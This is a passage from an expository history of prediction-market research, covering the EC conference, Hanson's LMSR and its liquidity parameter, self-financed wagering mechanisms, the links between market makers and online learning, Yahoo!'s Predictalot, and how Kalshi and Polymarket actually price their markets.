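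Chris Masse, who ran a blog about the industry, argued in *Posting On Midas Oracle versus Presenting At The Third WorkShop* (2008) that researchers who wanted to spread their ideas should blog there instead of presenting at the workshop. Masse counted 40 people in the room, compared with the blog's 1,600 daily readers.

The comparison slightly overstates the blog's audience, because 1,000 of the 1,600 were feed subscribers, who may not have read a given post. A research workshop also has a different purpose. Speakers want criticism from people who can find the mistake in a proof or know of a similar experiment, and the Chicago schedule set aside about ten minutes for discussion after each group of talks. Speakers also want to meet people they might work with. Abe Othman, who spoke that afternoon about inconsistent prices, had two papers on automated market makers at EC two years later, one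 of them written with Pennock. The workshop may have had nothing to do with that, but 40 well-chosen people are enough to find a new researcher, and one researcher can add a lot to a field that produces a handful of papers a year.

### A textbook chapter and a survey

Students who did not attend the workshops could learn the subject from "Computational Aspects of Prediction Markets", a chapter by Pennock and Sami in the textbook *Algorithmic Game Theory* (2007), edited by Noam Nisan, Tim Roughgarden, Éva Tardos and Vijay Vazirani. The chapter covers the difficulty of matching bets on combinations, the design of automated market makers, and how quickly a market can pool what its traders know. The book presents prediction markets as the same kind of topic as auctions and network routing, with theorems and open problems.

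Pennock's 2007 slides of the same title show how he introduced the subject to such readers. He used the example of forecasting whether there would be an outbreak of bird flu in Britain that year, when health experts, nurses and members of the public each have part of the evidence. According to Pennock and colleagues, the goal is a forecast as good as one from a central forecaster who has everybody's evidence. Theorists can then study how close a market can get to that standard and how much computation that takes.

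Chen and Pennock (2010) wrote *Designing Markets for Prediction* for the broader audience of *AI Magazine*. They compare a market designer to an engineer, who starts from a desired result and looks for rules that produce it. Most economic mechanisms are meant to make participants as well off as possible or to raise money. Chen and Pennock argue that a prediction market need not do either, because its purpose is to collect information and trade is only a means to that end. A sponsor who wants a forecast may be happy to lose money on the market.

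They set out five other goals that serve this purpose:

- *Liquidity*: traders can be paid for their information at any time, even when few other people are trading.
- *Expressiveness*: traders can bet on what they know in the form in which they know it.
- *Computational tractability*: a computer can work out the prices and trades in a reasonable time.
- *Incentive compatibility*: a trader's best strategy is to reveal everything honestly and at once.
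- *Individual rationality*: people are better off taking part than staying out.

These goals can conflict. Allowing more kinds of bets makes a market more expressive but can make its prices impossible to compute in practice. Liquidity also costs money, but a market maker that is willing to lose money gives informed traders a reason to take part. When traders can only trade with each other, one person's gain is another's loss, so a rational trader should wonder what the person on the other side knows. If everyone reasons this way, nobody trades, a result economists call the no-trade theorem.

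Incentive compatibility is the hardest of the five to achieve. Under Hanson's LMSR, a trader who trades only once does best by moving the price to the probability they believe is right, but one who can trade again later may do better by bluffing. Suppose the liquidity parameter *b* is $100, the price is 0.50, and Ann knows that the event will happen. If she honestly moves the price to 0.99, she gains 100 ln(0.99/0.50), or about $68. If she instead lowers it to 0.25, Bob might take this as evidence against the event, combine it with weak evidence of his own and push the price down to 0.10. Ann then raises it to 0.99. She loses $69 on her first trade and gains $229 on her second, for a total gain of about $160. Bob loses the extra $92 she makes by bluffing. He might have avoided this by ignoring her first trade, but he would then have to ignore honest traders as well.

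Chen and Pennock also warn in their survey that setting *b* is "more art than science". If *b* is 10, buying 50 shares in a market with two outcomes moves the price from 0.50 to above 0.99. If *b* is 1,000, the same purchase moves it only to about 0.51, and the sponsor's maximum loss rises from about $7 to $693. Chen and Pennock describe a modified rule, by Othman and others, in which *b* grows as people buy more shares, but the prices of all outcomes can then add up to more than $1, which works rather like a transaction fee.

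For questions that nobody can settle objectively, such as how good a film is, the survey describes *peer prediction*, which scores people against each other's reports instead of against an outcome. Under certain conditions, each person does best by reporting honestly as long as everyone else is honest.

In their survey, Chen and Pennock call the LMSR the "de facto" standard market maker and name Inkling Markets, Consensus Point, Yahoo! and Microsoft among its users. They describe Pennock's own dynamic pari-mutuel market only briefly.

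### How much space EC gave the subject

The number of papers at EC is a rough measure of recognition. The count here includes any paper, long or short, that is mainly about the design, behavior or accuracy of a market or betting scheme meant to produce forecasts. It excludes tutorials, workshop summaries and papers on how to score a single forecaster.

By this rule, EC 2003 had at least three such papers, counting the two-page summary of the Policy Analysis Market. Researchr, a bibliographic website, lists 42 papers for 2007, and two of them qualify. For 2008, dblp's *9th ACM-EC 2008* (2008) lists 38 papers, and the four that qualify had their own session, titled "Prediction markets". At least four papers in Researchr's list for 2010 qualify.

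The share of EC papers on prediction markets rose from about 5% in 2007 to about 11% in 2008, but that is an increase of only two papers, and there had already been three in 2003. The session title is better evidence that prediction markets had become a topic in their own right at EC.

The group of researchers was still small in 2007 and 2008. Pennock or Sami cowrote five of the six papers from those years, and the sixth, by Ghodsi and colleagues, answered a question from *Betting on Permutations*. The group had grown a little by 2010, when Chen and Vaughan had a paper without Pennock, and so did Othman and Tuomas Sandholm.

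### Pennock's posts at EC and the ACM journal

Pennock also did much unpaid work for the research community. He served on the program committee of EC 2004, which accepted 45 of 146 submissions, according to SIGecom, the ACM group that runs the conference. The ACM lists him as SIGecom's chair from 2007 to 2011, and the Rutgers biography says he was program co-chair and general chair of the conference at different times. These posts gave him influence over the direction of the field, but they don't explain the 2008 session by themselves, because papers are chosen through peer review under the program chairs, not by SIGecom's chair.

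The biography also calls Pennock "Co-Editor and Co-Founder" of the main journal in his field, the *ACM Transactions on Economics and Computation*. The co-editor title is correct. He and the economist Ilya Segal introduced themselves in *Editorial from the New TEAC Co-Editors-in-Chief* (2017), and ACM lists two terms for Pennock, the second ending in 2023.

The second half is harder to confirm. Pennock was not one of the journal's founding editors. Vincent Conitzer and Preston McAfee introduced the first issue in January 2013 and ran the journal until 2017. Their *Farewell Editorial* (2017) dates the original proposal to 2010, when Pennock was chairing SIGecom, so he may well have helped to get the journal approved, and "co-founder" could refer to that.

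### Other reasons for the growing interest

Much of the interest in prediction markets came from outside EC. Wolfers and Zitzewitz's 2004 survey introduced the subject to economists, and Surowiecki's book reached people who didn't read economics or computer science papers. The Policy Analysis Market may also have helped eventually. At the Yahoo! session, Hanson said that press coverage of the project had become steadily more favorable since its cancellation.

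According to the call for the 2007 workshop, Eli Lilly, Corning, HP, Microsoft and Google had tested internal prediction markets. Several start-ups were selling software or advice. The company trials gave economists new data, which showed, for example, that Google employees who sat within a few feet of one another tended to make similar trades. In November 2007 the economist Koleman Strumpf, who had spoken at Rutgers, organized a conference on company markets at the Kauffman Foundation. Its papers filled a special issue of *The Journal of Prediction Markets* (2009), edited by Leighton Vaughan Williams, an economist at Nottingham Business School.

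The law also looked as if it might change. In 2008 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the US futures regulator, asked for public comment on how to treat prediction markets. A group of scholars that included Hanson, Ledyard and Wolfers urged it to create a legal safe harbor for markets run by universities and other nonprofit research institutions, by government agencies, and by firms that let only their own employees trade. Fortnow wondered on his blog whether this would lead to more legitimate real-money markets in the United States.

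## Later work by Chen, Vaughan and younger researchers, and what reached real markets

Pennock worked in company research labs until 2020, so the younger researchers on his projects were mostly colleagues or interns with doctoral advisers elsewhere. Several of them later developed the subject at Harvard, Microsoft and other institutions. Some of their designs became public games, but the largest commercial exchanges used other designs.

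### How the collaborators came to work with Pennock

Yiling Chen, a colleague of Pennock's, earned her doctorate at Penn State in 2005 and then worked at Yahoo! Research before moving to Harvard, according to dblp's *Yiling Chen 0001*. Her advisers were Chao-Hsien Chu and Tracy Mullen, and her dissertation was titled "Markets as an Information Aggregation Mechanism for Decision Support", according to the Mathematics Genealogy Project's *Yiling Chen*. She had therefore chosen the subject before she joined Yahoo!. Her doctoral students at Harvard include Bo Waggoner and Chara Podimata, who both later wrote papers with Pennock.

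Jenn Wortman Vaughan first came to Yahoo! Research in New York as an intern in the summer of 2007, while she was a doctoral student of Michael Kearns at the University of Pennsylvania, according to her CV (Wortman Vaughan, 2024). She specialized in machine learning, which later proved useful for market design. After her doctorate she spent a year as a postdoctoral fellow at Harvard, where Chen was one of her two mentors, and then taught at UCLA. In October 2012 she joined Microsoft Research in New York, where Pennock was a colleague. He and John Langford, another coauthor from Yahoo!, were among the lab's founding members, according to Decision Science News' *We're moving to Microsoft NYC*. Vaughan now mainly studies how people understand and rely on AI systems.

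Nicolas Lambert was at Stanford in 2008 but did part of his work with Pennock at Yahoo!. He was still at Stanford when the same team published a journal version of one of their papers (Lambert, Langford and colleagues, 2014).

Rupert Freeman, one of the later researchers, was at Duke when he interned at Microsoft in 2016 and 2017, with Vaughan as a mentor. Between 2017 and 2020 he published five conference papers with her and Pennock, one of them also with Podimata. By 2021 he was at the University of Virginia.

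### Wagering mechanisms

Much of Freeman's work with Pennock and Vaughan continued a project that began at Yahoo!. A prediction market's price doesn't show what each trader thinks. Someone who agrees with the price has no reason to trade, and someone with little money may be unable to move it. A sponsor could use a proper scoring rule to pay people for individual forecasts, but that costs the sponsor money.

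Lambert, Langford and colleagues (2008), in *Self-Financed Wagering Mechanisms for Forecasting*, looked for a method that needs no sponsor. In a wagering mechanism, each person submits a forecast and a stake, and the organizer later divides the pooled stakes according to accuracy. In the team's version, the weighted-score mechanism, person *i* stakes *m*ᵢ, earns a score *s*ᵢ between 0 and 1, and makes a net profit of

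*m*ᵢ × (*s*ᵢ − (*m*₁*s*₁ + … + *m*ₙ*s*ₙ) / (*m*₁ + … + *m*ₙ))

Each trader's profit is their stake times the difference between their own score and the stake-weighted average score. Suppose two traders stake $1 each and report probabilities of 0.8 and 0.4, and the score is 1 minus the squared error. If the event happens, they score 0.96 and 0.64. The average is 0.80, so the first trader wins 16 cents from the second. If it doesn't happen, they score 0.36 and 0.84, and the first trader loses 24 cents. Each trader expects to gain 8 cents according to their own belief, so both are willing to bet.

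Each trader maximizes their expected profit by reporting honestly, whatever the other trader reports. A trader's report also affects the average, but by less than it affects their own score, so a better score always means a larger profit. Because the scoring rule is proper, the honest report has the best expected score.

Lambert and colleagues listed seven properties that such a mechanism should have:

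- *Budget balance*: the organizer neither gains nor loses money.
- *Anonymity*: payouts don't depend on who the players are.
- *Truthfulness*: honest reports bring the best expected payout.
- *Normality*: a change that raises one player's expected payout never raises another's.
- *Sybilproofness*: nobody gains by splitting a stake among fake accounts.
- *Individual rationality*: nobody expects to lose by taking part honestly.
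- *Monotonicity*: a larger stake magnifies an expected gain or loss.

The weighted-score mechanism has all seven properties. The team also proved that only a slightly larger family of mechanisms, whose scoring can depend on the total amount staked, has the first five. Earlier designs either required everyone to stake the same amount or lacked truthfulness. The paper won an award at EC 2008.

In *Removing Arbitrage from Wagering Mechanisms* (2014), Chen, Pennock, Vaughan and Nikhil Devanur of Microsoft showed that a participant in the mechanism can profit without risk whenever the others disagree. Suppose a third trader joins the example above, stakes $1 and reports 0.6, the average of the other two reports. If the event happens, this trader scores 0.84 and the average score is about 0.813. If it doesn't, the trader scores 0.64 and the average is about 0.613. The trader gains about 2.7 cents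 either way, half of it from each of the others, without knowing anything about the event. Any report between about 0.553 and 0.632 would also guarantee a profit.

The flaw lets some of the money go to people who bring no information, but it doesn't make lying worthwhile. A third trader who believes the probability is 0.9 expects to gain about 8.7 cents by reporting it, though they risk losing 27 cents. To make a riskless profit, a trader has to guess the others' average, since everyone bets at the same time.

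Under the remedy, the organizer compares each trader's score with the score that the others' average *report* would have earned, instead of with the others' average score. It then multiplies the difference by the trader's stake and by the others' share of the total stakes, which is two-thirds here. The trader who reported 0.6 now neither gains nor loses money. If the event happens, the trader who reported 0.8 gains 14 cents and the one who reported 0.4 loses 18. The organizer keeps the remaining 4 cents, and it keeps the same amount if the event doesn't happen.

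This gives up exact budget balance, although a company running the mechanism may like the profit. It also gives up normality, which requires that a trader not expect to gain when a rival's forecast improves in that trader's view. Suppose three traders with $1 stakes report 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7, and the second believes 0.4. The second trader expects to gain nothing, because the others also average 0.4. If the first trader switches to 0.4, the others' average rises to 0.55 and the second trader expects to gain 1.5 cents. Chen and colleagues proved that some such sacrifice is unavoidable, because any normal mechanism allows riskless profits if its payouts vary smoothly with the reports and nobody loses when everyone agrees.

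They suggested that an online advertising exchange could have companies bet, within milliseconds, on whether a user will respond to an ad. They obtained a US patent on real-time wagering in 2018, but the patent isn't evidence that anyone used the system.

*Strictly Proper Contract Functions Can Be Arbitrage-Free* (2021) deals with collusion, in which experts agree on their reports in advance to earn more in total whatever happens. Freeman, Pennock and Vaughan connected wagering to fair division, the study of how to share goods among people who value them differently. With Jens Witkowski and Andreas Krause, they also studied contests with a single prize, in which a forecaster may exaggerate to stand out. In *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (2021), Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues looked for rules that would give such contestants a reason to report honestly. *Decentralized Aggregation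 of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms* (2026) builds on the 2008 mechanism to combine forecasts from language models.

### Market makers as learning algorithms

Chen and Vaughan's other main project grew out of the connection with online learning in the 2008 complexity paper. At EC 2010, they showed that this connection extends well beyond the LMSR. A learning algorithm's regret is the gap between its total gain and that of the best expert it could have followed. They treated each outcome as an expert, its price as that expert's weight, and each purchase as a round in which the outcome gains one point per share bought. If purchases are small, the market maker collects the price times the number of shares, which equals the algorithm's gain. When an outcome happens, the market maker pays $1 for each of its shares, which equals that expert's total gain. The market maker's loss therefore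 equals the algorithm's regret, so any upper bound on one also applies to the other.

With Jacob Abernethy, they turned this into a general recipe for market makers. The designer decides which securities to offer, chooses a convex function *R*, and sets the cost function to

C(*q*) = max over *p* of (*p*·*q* − *R*(*p*))

where *q* lists the shares sold of each security and *p* ranges over the sets of prices that allow no riskless profit. *R* controls how fast prices move and how much the sponsor can lose. If there is one security for each outcome and *R*(*p*) is *b* times the sum of *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ, the result is the LMSR. *Smooth Quadratic Prediction Markets* (2025) starts from this framework and borrows from another learning method, steepest descent, to earn the market maker more while still capping its loss.

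Pennock, Langford and Alina Beygelzimer found that a market can also learn as wealth shifts among its traders. They assumed that traders bet to make their money grow as fast as possible over many bets, which is called Kelly betting. In an example from Pennock's 2015 slides, someone with $1,000 who thinks an event has a 10% chance should bet $52.63 when the price is 5 cents. If the event happens, that trader's wealth doubles, because their probability was twice the market's. Money therefore moves to the better forecasters. Under these assumptions, the price is the average of traders' beliefs weighted by their wealth, so it moves toward the better forecasters' beliefs.

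The three proved a limit on how much worse such a market can forecast than any one of its traders, provided everyone keeps betting by the Kelly rule. A forecast's penalty is −ln *r*, where *r* is the probability it gave to what happened. Over any series of events, the market's total penalty exceeds a given trader's by at most −ln *w*, where *w* is the trader's starting share of the money. For a trader who starts with 1% of the money, the gap is at most about 4.6, even after thousands of events.

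### Maps and games for the public

Fortnow, Pennock and Chen also made existing market prices easier to read by building an interactive map that colored each US state by how likely it was to go Democratic or Republican in presidential, Senate and governors' races. Fortnow recalls in his blog post *Prediction Markets Redux* (2026) that the data came from the betting exchange Intrade, and that the maps ended when Intrade went out of business.

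A map of separate probabilities can't show how likely two states are to vote the same way. Yahoo! tried a market that could answer such questions about sports. Pennock (2010), in *Implementing a 9.2 Quintillion Outcome Prediction Market*, described Predictalot, a game in which people bet virtual points on the US men's college basketball tournament. The market covered 63 games, which gave it 2⁶³ possible outcomes. Players could bet on almost anything, such as whether the sum of the final four teams' seeds would be a prime number. A later version covered soccer's World Cup.

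The 2008 method for exact pricing of tournament bets worked only for certain kinds of bets. Predictalot allowed many more, so it estimated LMSR prices by importance sampling. It draws random tournaments in a convenient way, then weights them to correct for the difference between the sample and the market's probabilities. For example, suppose all outcomes start out equally likely, *b* = 100, and traders have bought 50 shares of "team A wins the championship" and nothing else. In a sample of 1,000 tournaments, A might win 16. The program gives each of those 16 a weight of e^(50/100), or about 1.65, and each of the others a weight of 1. A's estimated price is its share of the total weight, about 2.6%, up from 1.6%. Estimates are least reliable for very unlikely bets, which may not win in any of the sampled tournaments.

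In 2012, Pennock and colleagues at Microsoft ran a similar market, PredictWiseQ, on the US elections. They used many small markets, each easy to price, and a program that looked for contradictions between them. Suppose "the Democrats win Florida" costs 50 cents and "the Democrats win Florida and Ohio" costs 55. The second can't be more likely than the first, so anyone can buy the first, sell the second and make at least 5 cents without risk. The program makes such trades itself, which corrects the prices and stops traders from profiting just because they have faster computers.

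According to Pennock's slides, 437 people made 3,137 trades in 514 types of security during the seven weeks before the election. Of those types, 261 had only one trader each, so an auctioneer would often have found no match for those bets. But 437 traders are too few to show how such a market would work on a commercial scale.

### What Kalshi and Polymarket use

Prediction markets fell out of favor in 2016, when they failed to predict the Brexit vote and Donald Trump's victory, but they have since returned on a much larger scale. Kalshi and Polymarket now offer Americans real-money markets, which were legal only for very low stakes twenty years ago, according to Fortnow's post. In *How Prediction Markets Are Taking Control of Everything*, Futrelle (2026) cites figures from the research firm TRM Labs showing that monthly trading in prediction markets grew from $1.2 billion in early 2025 to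 more than $20 billion by January 2026.

Kalshi and Polymarket both rely on limit order books, as *Optimal Market Making in Prediction Markets* (2026) explains. An order book lists traders' offers to buy and sell and matches compatible ones. This is the auctioneer's approach, which is older than Pennock's research. Neither exchange uses the LMSR, the dynamic pari-mutuel market or wagering mechanisms.

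The LMSR makes trading possible in markets with too few traders, at the sponsor's expense. A popular election or football contract already attracts plenty of traders, including some who post both buying and selling prices in the hope of earning the difference, so an exchange that collects fees has little reason to subsidize it. The exchange has more reason to subsidize contracts on obscure questions, where an order book may be empty.

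Research on combination bets is the closest to the exchanges' current business. A parlay pays only if several events all happen. According to Next Event Horizon's *What We Learned About FanDuel And Prediction Markets In Q1 Earnings*, parlays rose from 17% of Kalshi's volume in March 2026 to about 23% in April, then to between 25 and 30%. Whoever prices a parlay must judge how the events are connected. If two events each have a 60% chance, a parlay that pays $1 if both happen is worth 36 cents if they are independent, but 60 cents if they always happen together.

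*LOPMM* (2026) and *ParlayMarket* (2026) propose automated market makers for parlays. *LOPMM* cites at least seven papers that Pennock cowrote, as well as a betting guide according to which Polymarket has no built-in tool for combining bets. Researchers working on parlays clearly know this literature, but their proposals don't show that an exchange has adopted it.

Automated market makers handle large sums elsewhere. *Efficiency of Constant Log Utility Market Makers* (2025), by Papireddygari, Wang and colleagues including Pennock, lists the forecasting site Manifold Markets and the cryptocurrency exchange Uniswap among their users. Uniswap trades over $1 billion a day. Under its basic rule, each trade must leave the product of its reserves of two assets unchanged. This is equivalent to a market maker that Chen and Pennock described in 2007, which sets prices to keep its own expected logarithmic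 utility constant. But the developers of such exchanges devised their rule independently, and researchers proved the general equivalence only in 2024.

With two outcomes, the 2007 design behaves much like the LMSR. If it starts with $100, a trader pays about $28.08 for the first 50 shares of one outcome and raises that outcome's price to about 0.62, almost the same as under an LMSR with *b* = 100. But the sponsor's maximum loss stays at $100 however many outcomes there are, while under the LMSR it grows with the number of outcomes. An operator can therefore add outcomes during trading.

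Papireddygari and colleagues prove that these prices are also #P-hard to compute, even if traders bet only on statements such as "A or B" and "A or not B". Suppose traders buy the same huge number of shares in each of several such statements. At the resulting prices, the outcomes that make every statement true are equally likely, and one of them is almost certain to occur. If there are three such outcomes, a share in any one of them costs slightly less than a third of a dollar. Anyone who could compute that price could therefore count the outcomes, which is a known #P-hard problem.

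The paper also gives a method that, with high probability, approximates the correct price as closely as desired. This requires knowing the largest number of shares sold on any single outcome and how many outcomes are tied for that number. A program can find both quickly when people bet that a value, such as a stock price, will fall within a certain range.

Better pricing would not solve some of the exchanges' most visible problems. Fortnow mentions a US soldier who made $400,000 on Polymarket using classified knowledge of a coming raid in Venezuela. Such trades make prices more accurate in the short run, but he worries that they will drive away other traders, whose information the market also needs. Disputes over payoffs are another problem. In 2006, North Korea fired a test missile beyond its borders, but the security on that event paid nothing because the contract required confirmation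 from the US Department of Defense, which never gave it.
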